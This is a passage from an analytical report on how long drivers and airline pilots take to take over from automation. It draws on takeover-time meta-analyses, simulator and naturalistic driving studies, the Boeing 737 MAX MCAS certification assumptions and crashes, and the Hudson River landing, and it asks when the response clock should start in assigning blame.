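The researchers also left 47 of the 513 takeovers out of their analysis. In 16 of these, the driver took control before the request or forgot to press the button that switched driving modes. The other 31 had incomplete questionnaires or equipment faults. Such exclusions are normal and probably made little difference to the averages, but an accident investigator would want to know about drivers who forget to switch modes.

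### Averages from 129 experiments

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 s. This is the mean of 520 averages, one for each group of drivers in each set of conditions. Liang and colleagues repeat Zhang and colleagues' figure in their review, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the averages in three ways:

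- They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. Because the rest of the experiment stayed the same, the phone probably caused any difference. The drawback is that each comparison draws on only 4 to 17 experiments.
- They looked for correlations across all the experiments. This uses far more data, but other differences between the experiments can mislead. For example, drivers who had to make a complex manoeuvre took over sooner, probably because experimenters mostly used complex manoeuvres in urgent situations.
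- They fitted a statistical model that combines both approaches. It estimates the effect of each condition with the others held constant and allows for some experiments producing slower times than others overall.

The table gives the effects on average takeover time estimated by the first and third methods. The model's figures are changes from a typical case with an average of 2.15 s. In that case, the situation is urgent, the request includes a sound, no other traffic is nearby, and the driver is looking at a hands-free task.

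| Change in conditions | Effect within experiments | Effect in the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s | Not included |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Not included |
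| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Not included |
| A sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |

Drivers take longer to regain control when they have more time to do so and when they are holding a device, according to all three methods. Across all the experiments, drivers holding a device averaged 3.61 s, compared with 2.54 s for the rest. The size of the handheld-device effect is less certain, because the within-experiment estimate is more than twice the model's. The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer experiments.

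A handheld device probably slows drivers because they have to put it down. Zhang and colleagues cite one of their own experiments, in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the request. Most drivers could still respond in time despite the extra second if they had a 5 s window, but with a 2 s window the delay would make a rescue very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues recommend not letting drivers use handheld devices if they might have to take over urgently.

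Age had no clear effect on how long drivers took to regain control, although older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

### Slow drivers

Average takeover times differ widely between experiments. Drivers who had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign averaged 0.87 s, while drivers given a 60 s countdown averaged 19.8 s. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, reanalysed Zhang and colleagues' data and found that the 19.8 s average was the only one above 8.7 s.

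That does not mean that nearly all drivers take over within 8.7 s, because an average includes drivers who took longer. Zhang and colleagues found that when the average takeover time is longer, times usually vary more between drivers too, so the slowest fall even further behind. The correlation between the average and the standard deviation was strong, at 0.82.

A modest change in the average can therefore greatly change how many drivers are too slow. The next table uses results from an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review. The drivers were young, with no other task and a time budget of 7 s. The last column is an estimate that assumes a lognormal distribution, as in the earlier calculations.

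| Traffic | Average takeover time | Standard deviation | Estimated share slower than 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.58 s | 0.97 s | 2% |
| Medium | 3.32 s | 1.44 s | 12% |
| Heavy | 3.52 s | 1.17 s | 11% |

The average takeover time is only 0.74 s longer in medium traffic than in light traffic, but about five times as many drivers fail to take over within the 5 s window. An expert who reported only the averages would conclude that drivers had plenty of time in all three cases.

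The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues note that some drivers didn't, and that omitting them makes the published averages too low. If 19 drivers take 2.7 s each and the twentieth never reacts, the published average is 2.7 s, even though one driver in twenty would have crashed. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the risk of a crash or to decide how much time is safe.

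### Why drivers with more time take longer

Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which each extra second of time budget added 0.2 to 0.3 s to the average takeover time. According to Zhang and colleagues, drivers with time to spare often check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over. A slow takeover may therefore mean that the driver was being careful.

The time drivers believe they have may differ from the actual time budget. In an experiment by Wan and Wu, also included in Liang and colleagues' review, time budgets ranged from 3 to 60 s, yet average takeover times stayed between about 2 and 3 s. The drivers who averaged 19.8 s also had a 60 s budget, but a countdown showed them how long they had.

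A test-track experiment supports the same conclusion. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), Volvo employees rode in a car that a hidden driver controlled from the back seat, so that it seemed to drive itself. After half an hour, they received a request to take over, either 9 s or 18 s before the car would reach a stationary, car-shaped balloon. A vehicle in front blocked their view of the balloon, then swerved out of the way when the balloon was 3 s ahead.

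Drivers took about as long to look up, put their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation when they had 9 s as when they had 18 s. A likely reason is that both groups saw the same 6 s countdown for switching it off. Neither group could tell from the display how far away the balloon was.

Takeover time is therefore a poor measure of ability when drivers know they have plenty of time, as with the 60 s countdown. The 0.87 s average is just as misleading when used to judge a driver who had to put down a book and work out what was happening. A fair comparison requires drivers who were doing similar things in a situation that seemed equally urgent.

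Longer time budgets can still help. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a review's estimate that takeover time increases by 0.27 s for each extra second of time budget. On that estimate, lengthening the budget from 7 s to 10 s would make the average driver 0.8 s slower to take over but leave 2.2 s more for avoiding the hazard. Pipkorn and colleagues also found that drivers who got the earlier request braked sooner, in some cases before they could see the balloon.

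### How much time produces a good takeover

Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommended time budgets from 5 s to 15 s, depending on the drivers, the situation and what counted as a good result. In ten of the experiments, the recommended budget exceeded the typical takeover time by 6 s on average. The takeover times averaged 2.65 s, so drivers may need more than twice as long to deal with the situation as to start acting.

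The 6 s figure depends heavily on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the ten experiments, they recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one they had tried. If they had tried longer ones, they might well have recommended those instead. The figure was lower in an experiment that set a maximum collision rate in advance, where drivers needed at least 4 s after taking over to stay below that rate.

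Liang and colleagues propose that results improve as the time budget grows, peak, and then slowly worsen because drivers who get a request very early may ignore it or find it annoying. The improvement when budgets are short has good support, but the decline is much less certain, since they did not measure the curve and call for experiments to test it. In one study they cite, older drivers preferred a budget of 45 s to one of 15 s.

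When judging whether a driver could have prevented a crash, only short warning times matter much. A driver who gets a takeover request 45 s ahead may find it irritating, but very likely has enough time to respond.

### First touch and adequate control

A driver can take over quickly but badly. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready varied little between situations. They suggest that this step is largely a reflex. Understanding the scene and choosing the right action is harder, and a driver can touch the controls before doing either.

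The UK government commissioned an experiment on this problem. In the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), 97 people each made eight drives in one of two simulators. During most of the drives they had something else to do, such as watching a film on a phone in a cradle, playing Tetris, reading a magazine or doing a puzzle. After 2 to 4 minutes, the car prompted them to take over because there were roadworks or a traffic jam had cleared.

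Participants using phones often carried on with the film or game after they started driving. This gave them quick takeover times but left their attention divided, so takeover time alone is not a reliable measure of how well someone supervises. Participants in general rarely checked their mirrors after the takeover request and looked mainly at the road and the speedometer.

Some participants took longer to take over than the 10 s after which an automated lane-keeping system may begin to stop the car. The Department for Transport treats this as a reason to doubt that 10 s is enough. It is weak evidence that drivers cannot take over within 10 s, because participants had 30 s, did not know about the 10 s limit, and were told to take over when they felt "ready and safe". Some were slow because they carefully put everything away first. The result still suggests that many ordinary handovers would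 take longer than 10 s unless drivers knew they had to hurry.

The two simulators measured different events. At University College London, participants took control by using the wheel or pedals, whereas at Loughborough University they said "Ready to drive" and a researcher gave them control.

The Delft researchers found that the speed and quality of a takeover have partly different causes. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded sooner, especially in the reflex-like first steps. Takeover quality depended more on what Liang, Kästle and colleagues call spare capacity, the gap between what drivers can manage and what the situation demands. A driver may therefore respond quickly to the warning beeps and still be overwhelmed by heavy traffic.

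Poor control can also make a timely response fail. In the lorry example, the point of no return is 2 s before the lorry because the calculation assumes full braking at 7.5 m/s² from the start. Suppose the driver is unsure what is happening and brakes at only 3 m/s² for the first second before braking fully. The car then needs 77 m to stop instead of 60 m, so the driver has to start braking 2.6 s before the lorry. The response window shrinks from 5 s to 4.4 s, although the driver's takeover time is the same.

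Some drivers take over too hastily. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers had 5 s or 7 s to take over and avoid a hazard. Some left their lane or steered late, and the car's accelerations were two to three times as strong as when people had been driving manually throughout. Zhang and colleagues also mention several studies in which responses were quick but dangerous. Very short takeover times can be a warning sign because they tend to occur when drivers are rushed.

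Driver-monitoring systems cannot easily detect whether a takeover is going well. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that keeping hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to taking over safely. It also cites an attempt to classify drivers' control in the first 3 s of a takeover as good or bad. Even with physiological sensors, the classifier scored only 64 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

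Sun and colleagues built a model of a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to fast-approaching objects and acts after a delay. In a test with 41 people, the model predicted dangerous takeovers earlier when it kept adjusting these limits to the driver's latest actions than when it held them fixed. This is consistent with a driver's abilities changing during the takeover. If so, a log showing that the driver held the wheel 2 s after the takeover request is weak evidence of whether the driver could have steered round an obstacle at that moment.

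### Simulators, test tracks and public roads

Only 5 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants may feel less need to hurry. But they also know something is going to happen, and most experiments tested each person in more than one condition. Since people were about a second faster the second time, repeated trials probably make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to be better at showing whether a condition speeds drivers up or slows them down than at measuring exactly how long they take.

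The available takeover times from real cars are shorter. Liang and colleagues report 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 s to 3.10 s, and the overall average was 1.14 s, less than half the 2.72 s from the experiments. The difference may be due more to the drivers than to the use of simulators. The drivers in the real cars were probably professional testers watching an unfinished system, which would make them far readier to take over than someone reading a magazine.

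In the experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, all the drivers avoided the balloon. Those with the 9 s takeover request responded only slightly later than drivers who had been using adaptive cruise control and steering for themselves. Pipkorn and colleagues argue that many simulator studies produce poor takeovers because the request and the hazard appear at the same moment. The drivers in their experiment had time to prepare before the hazard came into view.

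This is encouraging, but the experiment was small. Only 33 drivers received a takeover request. Even if the true crash rate were 9 per cent, a group that size would have about a 5 per cent chance of having no crashes. The participants also worked for the carmaker and had been told to be ready to take over at any time.

The largest set of takeovers on public roads comes from Level 2 cars. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers during everyday driving. Many of the drivers were volunteers who shared recordings from openpilot, driver-assistance software that can control a car or just record what its built-in system does. Each clip covers the 10 s before and after the system switched off.

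Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, which left 6,206. In about two-thirds of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The median gap was 0.08 s, so the switch-off time is close to when the driver first acted.

They also measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the 5 s after the switch-off than in the 5 s before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after the system switched off.

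Time to collision can fall even when the driver responds well. Suppose a car is 40 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 4 s. If the other car keeps its speed, braking at a steady 1.25 m/s² is enough to prevent a crash. But even if the driver brakes at 2 m/s², the time to collision falls for a little over a second, to about 3.9 s, before it starts to rise. Drivers also tend to take over when a situation is getting worse, so the time to collision would often have fallen anyway.

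Wang and Zhou also estimated how long the danger lasted. They counted a conflict as over once the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the gap had stopped closing, for at least a second. Half of the 2,031 conflicts were over within about 2.1 s, but roughly a quarter lasted more than 5 s. These durations are good evidence that the danger does not end when the driver first touches the controls.

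They then fitted a formula to how drivers braked after taking over:

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × (c ÷ s)

Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap and c is the closing speed, in metres and seconds. For a car travelling at 30 m/s and closing at 10 m/s, the formula gives braking of 4.4 m/s² at a gap of 40 m but only 1.9 m/s² at 80 m. Real drivers, like those in the simulators, seem to respond more strongly when the situation is more urgent. But the formula describes average behaviour, and Wang and Zhou chose its general form in advance.

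The study cannot show how long drivers take to respond to a takeover request. Timing in these clips starts when the system switches off, and in most cases the driver had already acted by then. Measuring takeover time would require knowing when the hazard appeared or when the car gave an alert. A driver who responded 0.5 s after noticing a problem and one who responded after 5 s could produce almost identical clips.

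Wang and Zhou found their cases by looking for moments when the system switched off, so a driver who should have taken over but never did would appear in the clips only if the system switched off for another reason. People who share recordings from driver-assistance software may also be more interested in its limits than most drivers are. The clips also can't show what would have happened if the driver had left the system on.

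### The evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers would need the takeover times of many ordinary drivers, not just the averages, to show whether a given window is long enough. Level 3 cars are the natural source because they issue takeover requests and can detect whether the driver responds. The records should show when the request was issued, when the driver first acted and when the driver had proper control of the car, as well as what the driver had been doing and whether it was the driver's first request.

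Researchers should keep drivers who never respond in the data. If a car stops itself after 20 s without a response, they can record a takeover time of "more than 20 s" instead of deleting the case. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers respond within 5 s, another 7 respond within 10 s and 3 never respond. Extending the window from 5 s to 10 s would help 7 drivers, but the last 3 would need some other protection, such as an automatic stop. A regulator could see this from the full data but not from an average of the 97 who responded.

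Estimating how often drivers fail to respond in time requires a lot of data when failures are rare. If 300 different drivers all respond within 10 s, researchers can be fairly confident that no more than about 1 per cent of similar drivers would take longer. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 drivers without a single failure. Most experiments so far have had far fewer participants, often around 20.

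Even a complete record would mix drivers who could not respond sooner with drivers who saw no need to. Manufacturers could help separate them by varying how early the car requests a takeover before a planned event. If the request came 15 s before a motorway exit for some drivers and 30 s before it for others, any difference in their takeover times would probably come from how much time they thought they had. The test would carry little risk because the car could still stop by itself.

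## How long pilots take to recognise and correct a fault

Airline pilots are much better prepared to take over from a machine than the drivers in takeover experiments. They train in simulators, memorise emergency procedures, work in pairs and have a professional duty to watch the aircraft while the autopilot flies it. Aviation regulators therefore let manufacturers assume that pilots will respond to some faults within a few seconds. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes gave strong evidence that this assumption can be wrong.

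### The times that certification assumes

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show that it stays safe when equipment fails. For some failures, the manufacturer may rely on the pilots to respond. The US rule on autopilots, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, forbids malfunctions that would cause a hazardous change of flight path even if the pilot started to correct them "within a reasonable period of time". Like the UN rules for automated cars, it doesn't specify a number of seconds.

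In its guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2014), which certifies US aircraft, separates the time a pilot takes to recognise a fault from the time between recognising it and starting to recover. The table gives these times for a sudden fault that drives a control to its limit.

| Phase of flight | Shortest normal recognition time | Delay after recognition | Recovery starts after |
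|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 1 s | 3 s | 4 s |
| Manoeuvring | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Approach | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Final phase of landing, such as below 80 feet | 1 s | None | 1 s |

Test pilots must wait for the specified delay after recognising the fault before they start to recover. The aircraft passes if they can then return it to normal flight without a dangerous manoeuvre. A pass is good evidence that an airline pilot who starts to recover after 4 s in cruise will succeed, but it gives no evidence about a pilot who takes 8 s.

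Slow faults have no fixed recognition time. The FAA accepts that an aircraft in cruise may drift sideways for a significant period before the pilots notice, unless an alert warns them that it is banking too far. The 3 s delay starts only when they recognise the fault, so the whole response could take far longer than 4 s.

In an early version of the guidance, the FAA (1965) already used delays of 3 s for normal climb, cruise and descent and 1 s for low approaches. Its justification was that operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and the autopilot at all times.

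A panel of aviation authorities later looked for research behind the FAA's times and found none, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The panel also noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer. The 1965 justification is a good reason to expect pilots to be watching, but it does not establish how quickly they can respond. The standard reaction times for drivers have the same weakness when experts present them as facts about what a driver could have done.

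When another aircraft comes too close, a collision-avoidance system called TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend. FAA guidance expects them to start responding within 5 s, or within 2.5 s if TCAS then reverses or strengthens the command. These times are easier to defend than the times for autopilot faults because TCAS tells the pilots what to do, so they don't have to work out what is wrong. Yet the 5 s allowed for the initial command is a second longer than a pilot in cruise has to notice an autopilot fault and start to correct it.

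### What Boeing assumed about the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. These engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of the airflow, but MCAS used only one at a time.

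Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading was still too high 5 s after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, lists four of its assumptions in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

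- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. Boeing rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". According to the House Committee, that rating was too low to require a safeguard such as a second sensor. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond therefore helped justify leaving out equipment that could have made their response unnecessary.

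The House Committee states that Boeing assumed pilots would respond within 4 s. It also states that FAA guidance expects pilots to complete the procedure in that time, but this overstates the guidance it cites, which allows 1 s for recognition and 3 s before the recovery starts. That guidance also concerns autopilots, whereas MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off.

A delay of a few seconds became more dangerous in 2016, when Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, instead of 0.6. In one of the later accidents, the first movement lasted 10 s. If the stabiliser moved at a steady rate and reached the new limit in that time, it would have moved 1 degree in the first 4 s, which is more than the old limit allowed.

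### The 10 s note

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would need longer than 4 s. In November 2012, one of its engineers emailed colleagues about simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by teamwork, responded in about 4 s. Another took more than 10 s to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether Boeing should adopt that rating, since some pilots might not recognise the failure quickly enough.

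Boeing included the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, giving about 4 s as a typical reaction time and warning that a reaction slower than 10 s would be catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing told the House Committee that it could find no record of sharing these documents with the FAA.

Two pilots are far too few to estimate how many pilots would respond slowly. But Boeing's pilots were testing this kind of failure in a simulator and probably expected it, so a slow response from one of them was a serious warning. Boeing repeated its simulator assessment after expanding MCAS in 2016 and decided to keep the same rating.

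The 10 s figure comes from a tightening turn, so it was not the time limit the crews faced in the accidents. Both crews kept their aircraft in the air for minutes after MCAS first moved the stabiliser.

### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The same thing had happened to the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, but a different crew landed it safely.

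| Flight | What the crew did about the stabiliser | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Lion Air flight | Countered several movements, then cut the power, briefly restored it and cut it again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 movements over 6 minutes, but not the last few fully | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Countered two movements, then apparently cut the power and later restored it | Crashed |

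On all three flights, the faulty sensor triggered the stick shaker as well as MCAS. The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may be about to stall. The pilots also saw alerts that the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. On Lion Air 610, the first officer asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed. The crew of the previous flight worked through three checklists, only one of which dealt with a runaway stabiliser.

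Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement without the faulty sensor, so the test pilots had none of these other alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts together would affect pilots' responses. The alerts add to pilots' workload and make it harder to decide which procedure to follow. The NTSB compared the accidents with Air France 447, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked speed sensors.

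None of the three crews, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first used the switches on the control wheel about 12 s after the stabiliser started to move. He may have been pulling on the control column before then, but he took much longer than the 4 s in the assessment to correct the stabiliser.

### Whether the crews could have prevented the crashes

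There is a reasonable case that the pilots could have prevented the crashes. Boeing's experts thought that pilots could manage a faulty sensor with "well-understood piloting techniques", and the crew of the previous Lion Air flight did so. After the first accident, the FAA told pilots to cut power to the stabiliser and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches, so they seem to have known about them, but the flight data suggest that someone later turned the power back on. About 5 s after the pilots' last two brief corrections, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the nose dropped.

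By the basic test, both crews had time. A person can flip two switches in a few seconds, and the flights lasted for minutes after the trouble began. But the crews first had to recognise which of several apparent problems was the dangerous one, and the Lion Air crew had to do so without the FAA's later instructions. When the Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabiliser, it was still pushing the nose down, so they also had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level.

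The crashes were therefore preventable in the sense that a sequence of ordinary actions would have avoided them. But they are poor evidence that the crews were careless, because Boeing had relied on the pilots to make a diagnosis that was artificially easy in its own tests.

A high success rate among crews would not have made the original design safe either, because the fault could occur many times over the life of the fleet. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause up to 15 more fatal crashes over that period. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, described the estimate at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 s. If the remaining crew in each hundred crashed, 15 crashes would correspond to about 1,500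 faults.

### Certification after the crashes

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle. It also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), independent experts found the new design safe and accepted a mandatory one-time simulator session for all MAX pilots. They left open a request that Boeing give the airspeed alert a suitable priority, to help pilots decide what to do first.

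The broader reforms have been slower. The NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a fault when they assume pilots will respond immediately. It also asked for validated ways to test such assumptions, and for systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required airliners certified after a two-year deadline to have alerting systems that help crews prioritise their responses. Congress later exempted two further versions of the 737 MAX, but required other safety improvements in exchange.

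Work on the response times themselves has taken even longer. The FAA drafted *System Design and Analysis* (2022), new guidance on safety assessments, to accompany a proposed change to its rules. A working group of aircraft manufacturers reviewed the recommendations from the crashes, and GAMA (2023) lists pilot response time among the group's twelve main topics. According to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, the FAA then aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. The amended autopilot guidance, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), remains active.

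### Expected and unexpected faults in simulators

The test pilots who assess a fault usually know that one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) examined how much this matters in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots regularly practise: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced these emergencies both as they are presented in training and in circumstances that made them hard to predict.

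Casner and colleagues found that pilots responded appropriately and similarly when emergencies came in a familiar way, but that their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots when the emergencies came unexpectedly. The researchers suggest that pilots get plenty of practice at carrying out procedures but little at recognising when they need them.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulator experiment in which 20 airline pilots followed the stall recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them.

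These experiments are good evidence that surprise worsens pilots' responses, because the same pilots did better when they knew what was coming. But the experiments are far too small to show how often a crew would fail, or to support the assumption that 99 out of 100 crews respond in time. They may also understate the problem, because pilots in a simulator, like drivers in takeover experiments, know that something is likely to happen.

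### US Airways flight 1549

Surprise also matters when investigators use a simulator to decide what a pilot could have done. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

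NTSB investigators tested whether the pilot could have reached a runway by having pilots attempt it in an Airbus simulator. They obtained 15 usable runs.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

The pilots landed successfully in 8 of the 15 simulator runs, but they had a full briefing and turned towards the airport as soon as the engines failed. They didn't have to find out what had happened, consider restarting the engines or choose where to go. Their success rate therefore doesn't show that Sullenberger had a better than even chance of saving the aircraft as well as the passengers.

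The investigators also tried a return to LaGuardia with a 35 s delay before the turn, to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and that attempt failed. The delay is plausible, since Sullenberger took control and told air traffic control that he was turning back within about half a minute of hitting the birds. He acted quickly, but by then he had used up time that the pilots who turned back immediately still had.

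One failed attempt doesn't prove that every return after a 35 s delay would fail. But the immediate returns are enough to defend the captain's decision to land on the river, because almost half of them failed even though the pilots knew what was coming, and an aircraft that fell short of the runway could have crashed into a crowded city. The NTSB concluded that the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival.

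Including the 35 s delay changes what we can conclude from the simulator results about what Sullenberger was able to do. An immediate turn was physically possible, but he could have chosen it only by guessing that both engines were beyond recovery. A fair test has to start with what the pilot knew at the time and allow time to learn the rest.

### Supervisors with less training

Airline pilots can fail to correct a fault even with minutes to spare. This is fairly strong evidence that nobody with less training can succeed in seconds when they have to diagnose the fault. A plant operator with a dozen alarms faces much the same difficulty as the MAX crews, which is why nuclear regulators allow about 30 minutes before a design may rely on the operator.

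Evidence from aviation about how long a supervisor needs to respond is much weaker when the right action is obvious. Drivers brake on every trip, whereas most pilots will never deal with a runaway stabiliser outside a simulator. A driver who sees a stationary lorry ahead may therefore start to brake sooner than an experienced pilot starts to correct an unfamiliar fault. Driving experiments are better evidence of how long a driver takes to brake than anything from aviation.

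Manufacturers of other machines would be unwise to borrow the FAA's 3 s. The figure lacks supporting research even for pilots, and it assumes that someone is constantly watching the instruments. A pilot also has a colleague to help, unlike a driver or a lone operator. In Boeing's 2012 tests, the pilot who responded in about 4 s had more help from teamwork than the one who took more than 10 s, though with only two pilots this may be a coincidence.

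Sherry and Bashatah (2025), in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, describe how the operators of many automated systems have become "interveners". Training could prepare them for this role, but the simulator experiments suggest that rehearsing a known procedure is not enough. Supervisors would also need to practise handling unexpected faults, with all the alarms that would sound in a real emergency.

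Lack of training is a good excuse for a supervisor who chose the wrong procedure while several alarms were sounding, but a poor one for a supervisor who had enough time to follow a single alarm's clear instruction, such as TCAS gives, and ignored it.

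## When the clock starts

When investigators judged what Captain Sullenberger could have done, they allowed him time to find out what had happened. A supervisor who loses time by not watching has a weaker claim to that allowance, and the verdict on that supervisor depends on when the clock starts. It could start when the machine gives an alert, when an attentive person would have seen the hazard, or when the supervisor stopped paying attention. The choice matters most when the machine fails without an alert.

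### A failure without an alert

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 30 m/s when its cameras fail to recognise a stationary lorry. The car neither brakes nor alerts the driver. As before, the driver has to start braking at least 2 s before reaching the lorry. The driver starts typing a message 12 s before reaching it and looks up only in the last second. An attentive driver would have started to brake within 1.5 s of seeing the lorry.

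The table gives the response window and verdict for a lorry that comes into view 7 s ahead and for one that a van hides until it is 3 s ahead.

| Start of the clock | Lorry visible for 7 s | Lorry visible for 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | No window, not preventable | No window, not preventable |
| Lorry comes into view | 5 s, preventable | 1 s, not preventable |
| Driver starts typing | 10 s, preventable | 10 s, preventable |

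The verdict in the bottom right corner is wrong. The driver had 10 s to put the phone down, but would still have hit the lorry even if they had. The earlier choice to type matters only if watching the road would have left enough time to brake.

Starting the clock at the alert suits a Level 3 car, whose driver may look away until the takeover request. SAE International expects the driver of a Level 2 car to act without waiting for an alert. The same rule would excuse that driver whenever the system failed without an alert, even if the driver saw the lorry 7 s ahead and decided not to brake.

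Starting the clock when the hazard comes into view fits the Level 2 driver's role much better. Its weakness is that it compares a real driver with an imaginary one who is always watching. A driver's abilities change from moment to moment, as in STIT logic, so the imaginary driver may still be able to stop the car when the real one no longer can.

### When a hazard counts as visible

Investigators also need a rule for when a hazard becomes visible. In *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) used one for 286 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in ordinary driving. They assumed that the driver got the first visual sign of danger when the inverse of the time to collision reached a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 per second, which a car at constant speed reaches 10 s and 5 s before hitting a stationary obstacle.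 In the lorry example, using the higher threshold would shorten the response window from 8 s to 3 s.

If a driver was looking away at that point, McDonald and colleagues started the clock when the driver's eyes returned to the road. This makes sense for predicting how people respond, since nobody responds to something they have not seen. It would be a poor rule for assigning blame, because the clock would start 1 s before the driver who was typing reached the lorry, and drivers could excuse themselves by looking away for longer.

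A driver may also see an obstacle before realising that the car will not stop for it. Many Level 2 cars brake for traffic, so a driver who sees the lorry 7 s ahead may wait for the car to slow down. If the car usually starts to slow 4 s before an obstacle, the driver discovers the failure only then and has 2 s left to react. A driver with a foot near the brake could still stop, but one who needs 3 s could not. Braking at once whenever in doubt would be safest, but a driver who always did so would get little use from the feature.

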